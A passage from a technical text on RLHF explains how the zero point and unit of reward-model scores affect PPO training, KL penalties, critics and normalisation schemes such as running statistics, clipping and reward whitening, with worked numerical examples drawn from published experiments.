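Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make that policy much harder to reach. Suppose the policy chooses between the two explanations with equal probability, and one parameter controls the choice. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by +0.5 if the policy sampled the first explanation and by −0.5 if it sampled the second. With scores of 3.2 and 1.2, the updates are +1.6 and −0.6, which average +0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Adding 100 to both scores changes the updates to +51.6 and −50.6, which still average +0.5 but have a standard deviation of 51.1. Reducing the standard deviation of the average update to 0.5 takes about 5 samples in the first case and more than 10,000 in the second. Subtracting the mean score, 2.2 or 102.2, makes both updates exactly +0.5.

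Tajwar and colleagues give this noise as the reason for standardising scores in each batch. Reward-weighted regression, one of the methods they compare, is sensitive to shifts in another way. It samples answers and trains the policy to imitate them, weighting each by e^(r/β) without dividing by Z(x). At β = 0.1, the usual value in their small-scale tests, a prompt with an offset of 1 would get about 22,000 times as much weight as a prompt with an offset of 0. Their implementation limits this problem by standardising the scores first.

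In PPO, the critic has to learn the level of the scores. Suppose its predictions start out 5 units too low at every token. The error appears at the end of the answer, where the score arrives, and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens, shrinking it by 5% per token with Huang and colleagues' settings. In a 53-token summary, the last token gets a spurious advantage of 5 and the first gets about 0.35. Early in training, the policy therefore learns to make whatever ending it sampled more likely, good or bad. If the critic's predictions are too high, the policy learns to make those endings less likely, including the token that stops the answer.

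Huang and colleagues initialise the critic as a copy of the reward model, which they say can greatly improve the first updates. The copy includes the bias of the last layer, so a constant added to that bias shifts both the scores and the critic's initial predictions. The copy is still a poor critic in the middle of an answer, because the reward model was trained to produce a meaningful score only at the end token. In one summary, the reward model's outputs for the earlier tokens were mostly between −7 and −2, while the final score was 0.65.

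Some PPO settings are also in units of score, and adjusting β does not compensate for them. Huang and colleagues set a limit of 0.2 on how far the critic's prediction can usefully move in one round of updates, so an initial error of 5 units takes roughly 25 of the run's nearly 2,000 batches to correct. Multiplying both the scores and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged, but the correction then takes about 250 batches.

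### When the zero changes the optimum

The offset cancels only if it applies to every possible answer. Many implementations break this condition by assigning a fixed reward of −1 to answers that run into the length limit, because a reward model that learned to score finished answers has no meaningful score for them. Ziegler and colleagues did this for continuations without a full stop in the right place and for summaries without a line break. Huang and colleagues did it for summaries without an end token, partly to encourage short summaries.

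The effect of this penalty depends on where ordinary scores lie. Ziegler and colleagues had standardised their scores, so −1 was one standard deviation below the average for the reference policy. Without standardisation, −1 may even be a bonus. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, the largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to summaries that ended properly. An unfinished summary with a fixed reward of −1 would have scored higher than both.

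The formula for π* shows how much this can matter. If finished answers have Gaussian scores, the optimum multiplies the odds of an unfinished answer by

e^( −(1 + μ)/β − σ²/(2β²) ).

Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers are unfinished, σ is 1 and β is 0.5. The optimal policy leaves about 0.1% of answers unfinished if the average score μ is 0, but 74% if μ is −4. Reward models with these two averages could fit the labellers' comparisons equally well. If the offset varies between prompts, the same policy may learn to finish its answers to some prompts and ramble on in others.

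Huang and colleagues did not run into this problem, and their trained models learned to end their summaries. For the same two posts, a trained policy's finished summaries scored 2.9 and 1.3, above the −1 penalty. The risk is greatest early in training, when most finished answers may still score below the penalty. Engineers can avoid it by standardising the scores before inserting the −1, or by setting the penalty a fixed distance below the average score.

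The zero point of the reward scale also matters if the number of rewards in an episode depends on the policy. Adding c to every reward adds c times the number of rewards to the total. Suppose a reward model scores every message an assistant sends, and training maximises the sum. If the assistant answers at once, its message scores 2.0. If it asks a clarifying question first, the question scores 1.0 and the answer 1.5, for a total of 2.5, so asking is better. Subtracting 1 from every score changes the totals to 1.0 and 0.5, so answering at once is better. At the optimum, adding c to every score multiplies the odds of a conversation relative to one with one fewer message by e^(c/β), which is 7.4 for c = 1 and β = 0.5.

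Averaging the scores instead of adding them would make the shift harmless, but it would also change the objective. In this example the averages are 2.0 and 1.25, so averaging favours answering at once whatever the offset. Ordinary RLHF avoids the problem by giving each answer a single score. The KL penalty does add a term for every token, but that term has a fixed zero point, where the policy and the reference policy agree. Subtracting a mean from these token-level rewards shifts the total by an amount that grows with the length of the answer, which changes the optimum.

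### Fixing the KL instead of the coefficient

An alternative to choosing β is to choose how far the policy should move and let β adjust. Ziegler and colleagues did this after finding that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. Their controller measures the relative error in the KL and limits it to 20% in either direction:

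e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

β rises if the policy has moved too far and falls if it has not moved far enough, by at most 2% per step. The researchers set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text. For summarisation, they kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The controller can compensate for a change of unit because training now maximises the average score subject to a limit on the KL, and multiplying every score by 3 does not change which policy solves that problem. In the Gaussian case, the coefficient that gives a KL of K is β = σ/√(2K). For a target of 2 nats, β is 0.5 if σ is 1 and 1.5 if σ is 3, as in the table. If β can change by at most 2% per step, tripling it takes at least 56 steps. If the controller updates once per batch, that is about 3% of the nearly 2,000 batches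 in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments.

The adaptive controller can also overshoot the KL target. The KL starts at zero, so β falls by 2% per step until the KL comes within 20% of the target. If this takes 100 steps, β drops to 13% of its initial value, and the KL may rise well past the target before β recovers.

The controller does not correct a badly placed zero in the reward scale. It changes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but an unfinished answer with a reward of −1 still beats a finished one with a score of −4. The controller also does not reduce the gradient noise from a poor baseline. Because it controls the average KL over all prompts with one coefficient, the policy can still move much further from the reference on prompts with widely spread scores than on the rest.

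Someone still has to choose the target. It is at least in nats, so it does not depend on the reward model's unit, but it should depend on how much that model learned from people. Aouad and colleagues prove that in their Gaussian model the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. In their experiments a large reward model took the place of human labellers, and smaller ones learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward that the smaller models could deliver grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted. The experiments do not supply a value of p for ordinary prompts, so the theory shows how the target should grow but not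 where it should start.

The two runs from Huang and colleagues that ended at about 50 and 85 nats show what can happen without a limit. Both did better on the training objective, score minus penalty, than the other runs of that size. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20% of the time, and the researchers found whole sentences without spaces in them. A target of 10 nats would have kept the policy closer to normal text but would not have corrected the reward model that gave those summaries high scores.

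## Normalising the reward model once, before training starts

The simplest way to give a reward model a known scale is to compute the normalisation constants once, before policy training. Engineers use the model to score a fixed set of answers, called the calibration set, and compute the mean and standard deviation of those scores. During training, they subtract this mean from every score and divide the result by this standard deviation. Because both constants stay fixed, a normalised score of 2 corresponds to the same raw score in the last batch as in the first.

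### The procedure

Neither constant needs a separate processing step, because both fit into the last layer of the network. If the raw score is w · h + b, the calibration mean is μ and the standard deviation is s, then

(r − μ) / s = (w/s) · h + (b − μ)/s.

Dividing the weights by s and replacing the bias with (b − μ)/s makes the reward model output normalised scores directly. With μ = 2.1 and s = 1.66, the scores for the two explanations of the blue sky change from 3.2 and 1.2 to 0.66 and −0.54. This is best done before copying the reward model to initialise the critic, so that both start on the same scale.

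Huang and colleagues corrected only the mean, by running the reward model once over 116,722 existing human-written summaries. This doesn't require generating new text or computing gradients.

The calibration scores should come from the same conditions as the training scores. The set should exclude unfinished answers, because the reward model can't score them meaningfully. Sampled answers should be generated at the training temperature, because a higher temperature makes them more varied and probably widens the spread of scores. Padding, the filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length, can also affect scores, though Huang and colleagues found that moving it from one side to the other changed their largest model's average score by only 0.0005. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, avoided padding by scoring one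 answer at a time.

The number of prompts matters more than the number of answers. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 among answers to one prompt, and the prompt offsets vary with a standard deviation of 3. The mean estimated from 1,000 answers has a standard error of 0.1 if each answer comes from a different prompt, but 0.3 if they come from 100 prompts with ten answers each, because answers to the same prompt share its offset.

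### Which answers should define the scale

Ziegler and colleagues sampled their calibration answers from the reference policy and normalised the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. They wanted to keep the scale constant across training, because in the runs that kept collecting labels they retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started from the original language model with a new random last layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The experiments with four random seeds showed that such a fresh start can move the average score by a unit or more. Without normalisation, the critic's predictions would have been wrong after each retraining, and the effective KL coefficient would have changed too. Three quarters of the additional labels were collected in the first half of the run, so most of these jumps would have come early. The reference policy stayed frozen,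 so for all 20 reward models a score of 0 meant the average reference answer and a score of 1 meant one standard deviation better.

OpenAI's later work shifted the scores but did not rescale them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted them so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did the same for InstructGPT, using labeller-written answers. The paper's stated reason is that the reward model's loss is invariant to shifts. After the shift, the gap between two scores is still a difference in log-odds, which is useful for checking calibration, but the strength of a given β still depends on the reward model.

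When the zero point is based on human answers, an average policy score above 0 means that the reward model rates the policy's answers above the human ones, but people may not prefer them. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models favoured long summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A policy can therefore score above 0 partly by writing longer answers.

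Training also starts from a score other than the human mean of zero. Labellers preferred one supervised model's summaries to the human references 43% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about −0.3. The gap can be much larger on a single post. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the supervised model's summary scored −3.4 and the human one −1.7. A fixed reward of −1 for unfinished answers would be higher than both, so setting the human mean to zero does not by itself make that reward safe.

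The answers in the preference dataset are another convenient choice, because they already exist. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes standardising with the mean and standard deviation of a calibration set as normal practice in open-source PPO code, and gives the preference data as an example of such a set. However, these answers often come from many models. UltraFeedback, which Hong and colleagues used, draws on 17 models ranging from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, so its answers probably differ more in quality than repeated samples from one policy do. If the dataset's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the policy's own scores have a standard deviation of 1, dividing by 2 reduces the policy's to 0.5. By the Gaussian formula, the optimum then has a quarter of the KL that a standard deviation of 1 would give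 at the same β.

Meta whitened the reward scores for Llama 2 (2023) to make training more stable and to balance the scores against the KL penalty. Samples from the reference policy are the best calibration set for that purpose, because the KL penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. Human-written answers are better if people need to interpret what a score of zero means.

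### Prompt offsets inflate the standard deviation

Even samples from the reference policy can give the wrong unit. The variance of the scores over many prompts has two parts:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' mean scores.

Only the variance within prompts affects the optimal policy, because an offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels. But the usual standard deviation also includes the variance between prompts. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 3 between them, the total is √(1 + 9) = 3.16. Dividing by this total gives the scores an overall variance of 1, but leaves a standard deviation of only 0.32 among answers to the same prompt. At β = 0.5, the Gaussian formula then gives a KL divergence of 0.2 nats, compared with 2 nats for a within-prompt standard deviation of 1, so the policy would barely move.

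More generally, if a fraction f of the variance lies between prompts, standardised scores give a KL of (1 − f)/(2β²). For the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer2, f was between 34% and 64%. Dividing by the total deviation would therefore reduce the KL by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.8, much less than the tenfold reduction in the example. The reduction could be greater in practice, because one policy's answers to a prompt may be more alike than those in HelpSteer2.

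An engineer who tunes β after normalising will compensate for this without noticing. Reusing that β with a different mixture of prompts causes problems. For example, if someone adds mathematics problems to a calibration set of ordinary conversations, and the reward model gives all mathematics answers low scores, the total deviation rises. The same β then holds the policy closer to the reference policy on the conversations too, although they have not changed.

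*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on aligning the ChatGLM models, reports large differences in score within and between tasks. It attributes these to the style and length of the answers and how well the reward model can tell them apart, among other causes. A high score was therefore not a reliable sign of a good answer unless the prompt and task were also considered.

Measuring the spread within prompts takes only two sampled answers per prompt. Half the squared difference between their scores, averaged over all prompts, estimates the within-prompt variance, and the square root of that average is the number to divide by. The explanations that scored 3.2 and 1.2 would contribute 2²/2 = 2. The offset cancels in each difference, so adding mathematics problems changes the result only if their within-prompt spread differs from that of the other prompts. A single divisor still lets the policy move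 further on prompts with widely spread scores than on the rest.

The offsets themselves can also be removed before training. *ChatGLM-RLHF* generates one reference answer y_ref to each prompt in advance and trains on

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

minus the usual KL penalty. Anything that the reward model adds to every answer for a prompt disappears from the difference. Early in training the policy's answers resemble the reference answers, so the rewards start near zero. The developers found training stable enough to do without any other normalisation of rewards or advantages. On AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language tasks, their 6-billion-parameter model improved from 4.58 to 4.90, although that gain reflects PPO training as a whole.

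Using a single reference answer's score as the zero point adds noise, because that answer may be unusually good or bad. In the example, the standard deviation between prompts falls from 3 to 1, which is the standard deviation of a single answer's score. Averaging the scores of four reference answers would reduce it to 0.5. This noise does not affect the optimum, but the critic has to learn the offset it adds to each prompt.

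### Fixing the zero while the reward model is learning

An extra term in the reward model's loss can also hold the scores near zero. To see what such a term does, describe a pair of scores by its midpoint m and its gap d. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on d, so a penalty can move m freely. Two natural penalties are

(r_chosen + r_rejected)² = 4m²

and

r_chosen² + r_rejected² = 2m² + d²/2.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the penalty on the sum of the two scores, and Hugging Face's TRL training library added it as an option. The penalty is lowest when the scores sum to zero, so scores of 3.2 and 1.2 would move towards 1 and −1 without changing the gap between them.

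*ChatGLM-RLHF* adds the penalty on the square of each score because the score distribution fluctuated strongly during training. This penalty centres the two scores in a pair around zero and shrinks the gap between them. For a pair of answers with one label, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.4 when the penalty coefficient is 0.01, and at about 1.6 when it is 0.1. The coefficient therefore helps to set the scale of the scores as well as their zero point.

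The difference between the two penalties fades when labellers compare several answers to one prompt. Applying the sum penalty to every pair among K answers gives

(K − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)².

For two answers, the penalty is just the squared sum of their scores. For four, it also includes 2 Σ rᵢ², which pulls every score towards zero and narrows the gaps between them. InstructGPT's training used every pair of answers in a labeller's ranking, so the sum penalty would have affected the unit of its reward scores too.

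Centring each pair also discards information. If one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two poor ones, both pairs end up centred on zero. This doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but it would make the scores less useful for selecting the best answers across prompts. The centring penalty acts only on the training pairs, so whether scores centre on zero for new prompts depends on how well the network generalises.

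Hong and colleagues constrain a whole batch at once. Their loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + λ (mean of all scores in the batch)².

A batch of 128 comparisons has 256 scores, and the term is zero if those scores add up to zero. An offset of +5 on one prompt can balance an offset of −5 on another, so the term fixes the overall zero but not each prompt's offset.

The researchers were mainly trying to reduce overfitting. They found that the weights of the last layer kept roughly their initial length during training, while the internal states of chosen and rejected answers moved further apart. The lengths of these states also became more variable, which the researchers consider a major cause of poor generalisation. They argue that their term restrains answers with extreme scores, and give a gradient proportional to each answer's own score. Differentiating the squared mean gives something else. The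 gradient with respect to every score is

λ × (batch mean) / (number of comparisons),

which is the same for an extreme answer and an ordinary one. If the batch already averages zero, a score of 20 receives no correction at all. The lengths of the internal states did vary less in models trained with the term, but this must be an indirect effect of moving all the scores together through shared weights.

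To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human labellers. They measured how closely the trained models' rankings matched ArmoRM's on new prompts, using answers from language models that had not contributed to the training data. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.587 to 0.611 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 0.5566 to 0.5573 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, which sorts pairs of answers by difficulty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

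| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

At λ = 0.01, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on hard pairs but fell by 6.5 on easy ones and 1.5 on normal ones, so the overall score hardly changed. The researchers consider this a good trade because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted the trained policy's quality.

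The evidence from trained policies is mixed. With ArmoRM as the judge, a policy trained against the regularised 3-billion-parameter reward model improved throughout training, while one trained against the ordinary version stopped improving about halfway. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models and λ = 0.001, regularisation raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.41% to 9.02%. This benchmark compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong model, adjusting for length. The gain of 0.6 percentage points, which the paper describes as 7%, is smaller than the win rate's sampling error of about 1 point. The effect on answer length was clearer, with a fall of 39%.

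A better-placed zero point cannot explain the shorter answers. The policies were trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't affect training. Either the regularisation term changed the gaps between answers' scores, or the two reward models differed in some other way. The ordinary one was a published Skywork model, whereas the researchers had trained the regularised one themselves.

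### Rewards for parts of an answer

A single mean and standard deviation suit a reward given once, at the end of an answer. Yin and colleagues trained a reward model that scores each short segment of an answer, typically a few words long. A new segment begins wherever the language model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain. They still train the reward model on comparisons of whole answers, using the average of the segment rewards as each answer's score. During PPO, they divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and train the policy to maximise the total reward.

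The researchers found that the mean and spread of the rewards depended on where in the answer a segment occurred. They scored 60,000 examples from the preference data and recorded each segment's relative position p, which is 1 for the last segment. They then fitted

Mean(p) = a log p + b and Std(p) = c log p + d,

and used these functions to standardise each segment's reward according to its position. The table compares this with simpler choices for a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The first two columns are win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench is a grade out of 10.

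| Normalisation | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.9 | 7.25 |
| One mean and deviation for all segments | 17.3 | 31.3 | 7.14 |
| Mean and deviation of final segments | 20.3 | 29.2 | 7.10 |
| Dependent on position | 31.1 | 34.0 | 7.65 |

Before PPO, the model scored 18.9, 25.1 and 7.33, so training with one mean and standard deviation for all segments made it worse on two of the three benchmarks. Training with a single reward for the whole answer, standardised in the usual way, reached 27.1, 31.3 and 7.46. Segment rewards beat that only with the position-dependent normaliser.

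Yin and colleagues use greetings to explain the failure. Opening phrases contain little information and receive low rewards. Subtracting the average over all segments makes those rewards strongly negative, so the policy learns to leave out the greeting and becomes impolite. Subtracting the average for opening segments instead brings the rewards close to zero.

The sum of the rewards complicates this explanation. Leaving out a greeting shifts the relative positions of all the remaining segments, and over a whole answer the fitted means add up to almost the same total as the overall mean repeated for every segment. So before the division by Std(p), omitting the greeting changes the total reward by nearly the same amount under both methods. The methods differ in where in the answer the rewards arrive. PPO passes a reward back mostly to nearby tokens, so until the critic has learned that openings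 score low, a large negative reward for the greeting discourages the greeting in particular. Dividing by Std(p) also changes how much each segment counts towards the total. The experiment introduced the position-dependent mean and deviation together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

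## Running mean and variance during training

Normalisation constants computed before training are based on a fixed set of answers. As the policy improves, its scores may average 3 instead of 0, and their spread may change too. To follow these changes, the training program keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation, updates them with every new batch, and normalises the batch with the latest values. This removes the need for a calibration set, but the unit of the reward then changes during the run.

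### The algorithm on two small batches

A common choice is Welford's algorithm, which updates a variance without storing the old scores. The program keeps three numbers: the count n of scores so far, their mean m, and the sum M of their squared deviations from the mean. For each new batch, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the batch's own count k, mean m_b and sum of squared deviations M_b.
2. Merge them with the stored numbers. With d = m_b − m and the old n on the right-hand side, the new mean is m + d k/(n + k), the new sum is M + M_b + d² n k/(n + k), and the new count is n + k.
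3. Take the standard deviation s = √(M/n).
4. Replace each score r with clip( (r − m)/s, −δ, δ ), which sets anything above δ to δ and anything below −δ to −δ.

In this example, the first batch is the four explanations of the blue sky, with scores of 3.2, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2. Then m is 2.0, M is 2.24 and s is 0.75. A later batch has scores of 5.2, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2, so its mean is 4.0 and its M is 2.24. Merging the two batches gives a mean of 3.0, an M of 2.24 + 2.24 + 8 = 12.48, and an s of 1.25. The table shows the results for δ = 1.5.

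| Batch | Raw scores | Standardised | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2, 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 | 1.50, 0, −0.53, −1.07 |
| Second | 5.2, 4.0, 3.6, 3.2 | 1.76, 0.80, 0.48, 0.16 | 1.50, 0.80, 0.48, 0.16 |

A raw score of 3.2 received the highest reward in the first batch and the lowest in the second. The running standard deviation rose from 0.75 to 1.25, although the scores had the same spread within each batch. The extra variance came from the change in the mean between batches.

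Welford's algorithm gives every score the same weight, so the thousandth batch contributes only 0.1% of the estimate. An exponential average reacts faster. It multiplies the old mean by 1 − α and adds α times the new batch's mean. It updates the mean of the squared scores in the same way, then subtracts the square of the mean score to get the variance. With α = 0.1, the second batch above would give a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.96.

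The choice matters most when an unusually large value arrives. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that an average over a long history barely reacts to such a value, so the resulting update may be large enough to harm learning. They prove that if the program updates an exponential average with each value before normalising that value, the normalised value can never exceed √((1 − α)/α) in size, which is about 100 for α = 0.0001. This guarantee is lost if the program normalises first.

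### Four operations with similar names

PPO code can normalise at several points, and the names for these operations vary between sources. Lambert, for instance, uses "normalization" for mapping rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and "whitening" for giving them zero mean and unit variance. The table separates the operations by what they act on.

| Operation | Acts on | Mean | Statistics from |
|---|---|---|---|
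| Reward scaling | The reward, usually before any KL term | Left in place | All batches so far |
| Standardisation with clipping | The score, before the KL term | Subtracted | All batches so far |
| Reward whitening | Token rewards, including the KL terms | Subtracted, then added back | Current batch |
| Advantage whitening | Token advantages | Subtracted | Current batch |

Reward scaling comes from robot control and games, where a reward arrives at every step. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) describes the procedure used in OpenAI's PPO code. The program keeps a rolling sum R, which it multiplies by a discount factor (0.99 in the paper's experiments) before adding each new reward, and then divides that reward by the running standard deviation of R. It doesn't subtract the mean, which makes sense in these tasks because a simulated robot that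 stays upright for longer collects more rewards.

Advantage whitening happens last, after the advantages have been computed from the critic's value estimates. The PPO listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the mean of all the token advantages in the batch and divides by their standard deviation plus 0.00000001 to prevent division by zero. This makes the size of the policy update largely independent of the reward's unit. Subtracting a constant from the advantages is harmless on average because it acts as a baseline, whereas a constant subtracted from every token's reward adds up over the answer.

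### Before or after the KL penalty

Standardising the score and then subtracting the penalty gives

(r − m)/s − β × log-ratio,

for which the effective KL coefficient is βs. Subtracting the penalty first and dividing the result gives

(r − m − β × log-ratio)/s,

for which it is β, because score and penalty shrink together. Take a score of 3.2, a log-ratio of 2 nats, m = 2.0, s = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The first order gives 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, and the second gives (1.2 − 0.2)/0.5 = 2.0. In units of the raw score, a nat costs 0.05 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

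Reward whitening and advantage whitening both happen after the KL penalty has entered the reward, so their division rescales the score and the penalty together and preserves the balance between them. Standardising the score changes that balance because it rescales the score before the penalty is added. If code divides the score by a running standard deviation s and later whitens the rewards or advantages, the effective KL coefficient relative to the raw score is still βs.

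Clipping also belongs before the penalty, so that moving further from the reference policy always increases the deduction from the reward. If the program clips the sum of score and penalty instead, an answer that has already reached −δ can drift further without lowering its reward.

### How the effective coefficient drifts

The effective coefficient βs stays constant throughout a run if the standard deviation s is fixed before training, but it keeps changing if s is a running estimate. If s falls from 2 to 0.5, the effective coefficient falls from 2β to 0.5β, even though β stays the same.

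This can change the optimal KL substantially, because the optimal KL is inversely proportional to the square of the effective coefficient. Suppose the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2 within each prompt, and β is 0.5. The effective coefficient starts at 1, and the Gaussian formula gives an optimal KL of 2 nats. After the fall, the coefficient is 0.25 and the optimal KL is 32 nats.

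The deviation may fall because the policy's answers become more alike. The smaller deviation can then weaken the penalty, which lets the policy concentrate further and reduces the deviation again. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) measured such a fall in training on reasoning tasks without a learned critic. On easy data, where rewards were already concentrated, the deviation quickly became very small, and dividing by it made the updates too large. Leaving out the division made training more stable.

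The running deviation can also rise. If the average score climbs steadily from 0 to 6 while the spread at any one time stays at 1, the variance over the whole history ends at 1 + 36/12 = 4. The running deviation doubles, and so does the effective coefficient, so the penalty becomes stricter simply because training has raised the scores. An exponential average with a short memory avoids most of this effect, but it reacts sooner if the scores become concentrated.

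Engineers can detect either kind of drift by logging βs next to the KL. To prevent it, they can freeze m and s after an initial period, or divide the score and the penalty by the same number. The adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues would also compensate, but it would take about 70 steps to offset a fourfold change.

Running statistics have one advantage over fixed constants. If the code inserts a reward of −1 for unfinished answers after standardising, that reward always lies one running standard deviation below the running mean. With fixed constants, the gap between that reward and the mean score grows as the policy's scores rise. This advantage requires excluding unfinished answers from the running statistics.

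### Experiments with scaling and clipping

Reward scaling makes a clear difference in control tasks. Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations of four implementation tricks, using five random seeds and a range of learning rates for each. Agents reached the highest rewards only with reward scaling, a decaying learning rate and a particular network initialisation. However, scaling may help simply by putting the rewards into a convenient unit. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that scaling more than doubled the average reward on three such tasks, but that multiplying all rewards by one suitable constant worked equally well, so the running statistics themselves added nothing.

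For language models, the main early evidence comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on a subset of their Chinese conversation data and changed parts of PPO to see which kept training stable. With plain PPO, the policy collapsed into a few patterns that earned high scores. Its answers became longer and more predictable, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged them better.

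Reward scaling alone did not help, and the training curves followed the same course with and without it. This is unsurprising in RLHF, where a reward model trained on comparisons usually produces scores with a spread of one or two units, which need little rescaling. The Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its gradient's size, also removes much of the effect of scale, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observed in agents playing Atari games.

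Standardising and clipping made training more stable. Zheng and colleagues write the normalised reward as

clip( (r − mean)/standard deviation, −δ, δ ).

One of their settings, δ = 0.3, was very strict. If the standardised scores are Gaussian, 76% of them lie outside ±0.3, and the reward then shows little more than whether an answer was above or below average. Even so, the score, the KL and other measures kept rising, which the researchers took as a sign that the stability was temporary and training would collapse if it ran longer.

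The moving mean may explain why clipping only delayed the problem. In raw units, the ceiling on the reward is m + δs. In the two-batch example it rises from 3.1 to 4.9, so a score above the ceiling in the first batch could be well below it in the second. Clipping limits how much one answer can contribute to one update, but it does not limit how high the raw score can eventually climb if the statistics keep moving. If m and s were fixed before training, the ceiling would not move.

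Looser clipping let the policy change more and reach higher scores in the second half of training, but human evaluators did not find the answers better. The researchers therefore could not use the score to choose δ. They recommend relaxed clipping together with other constraints on the policy. In their experiments, only a penalty on the KL or on the policy's entropy (how spread out its choices are) kept training stable for long. They advise against the entropy penalty because it was too sensitive to its settings.

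The final recipe, PPO-max, standardises and clips each batch of scores using the mean and variance of past scores, and then subtracts the KL penalty. The effective KL coefficient can therefore drift as the running standard deviation changes. The recipe also starts the critic as a copy of the reward model and trains the critic before the policy. It limits the size of gradients and of changes to the critic, and mixes in ordinary language-model training. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about helpfulness, annotators preferred PPO-max's answers 44% of the time and the supervised model's 30%. These results show that the whole recipe works, but not how much the normalisation contributes.

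Adding more normalisation did not always help either. In a further test, standardising and clipping the advantages interfered with clipping the critic's loss. Training converged when reward scaling was combined with a clipped critic loss, and also when both rewards and advantages were standardised and clipped. Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing the two approaches. They say they aimed more for stability than for the best final policy.

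Newer work has not isolated the effect of whitening. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) whitened rewards, clipped them at three standard deviations, and restored earlier weights when training went wrong. In all 15 runs, the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, stayed within 15% of its starting value. But the comparison runs without these measures also lacked other essential parts, and in one of them no gradient reached the trainable weights.

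### Reward whitening and shorter summaries

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on its own in their summarisation experiments. With whitening, the policy wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. But among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well. GPT-3.5 generally favoured longer summaries, so the difference in length could explain the lower win rate. The main length-controlled comparison used the largest model and one random seed.

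The researchers do not explain why whitening shortened the summaries, but their printed code suggests a possible reason. The function subtracts the mean m of the token rewards, divides by their standard deviation s, and then adds m back. (The paper's prose attaches this last step to the wrong setting of an option, but the training call uses the setting that adds the mean.) A token reward r becomes

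(r − m)/s + m = r/s + m(1 − 1/s).

The first part changes the unit, and the second adds the same constant to every token's reward. Dividing by s alone would give a mean of m/s, and the constant is the difference between m and m/s.

To see how large the constant can be, suppose the summaries are 50 tokens long and their scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If we ignore the KL terms, every token but the last has a reward of 0. Then m is 4/50 = 0.08, and the mean of the squared rewards is (16 + 4)/50 = 0.4, so s is about 0.63. The constant is 0.08 × (1 − 1/0.63), or about −0.05 per token. In raw units, each token lowers the total reward by about 0.03, so a summary with ten extra tokens must score about 0.3 higher to make up for them.

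The constant's sign depends on the batch. If the average score were −4, the same calculation would give a bonus of 0.03 per token, which would favour longer summaries. Whitening could have this effect early in training, when many scores may be negative. The constant is zero only if m is 0 or s is 1.

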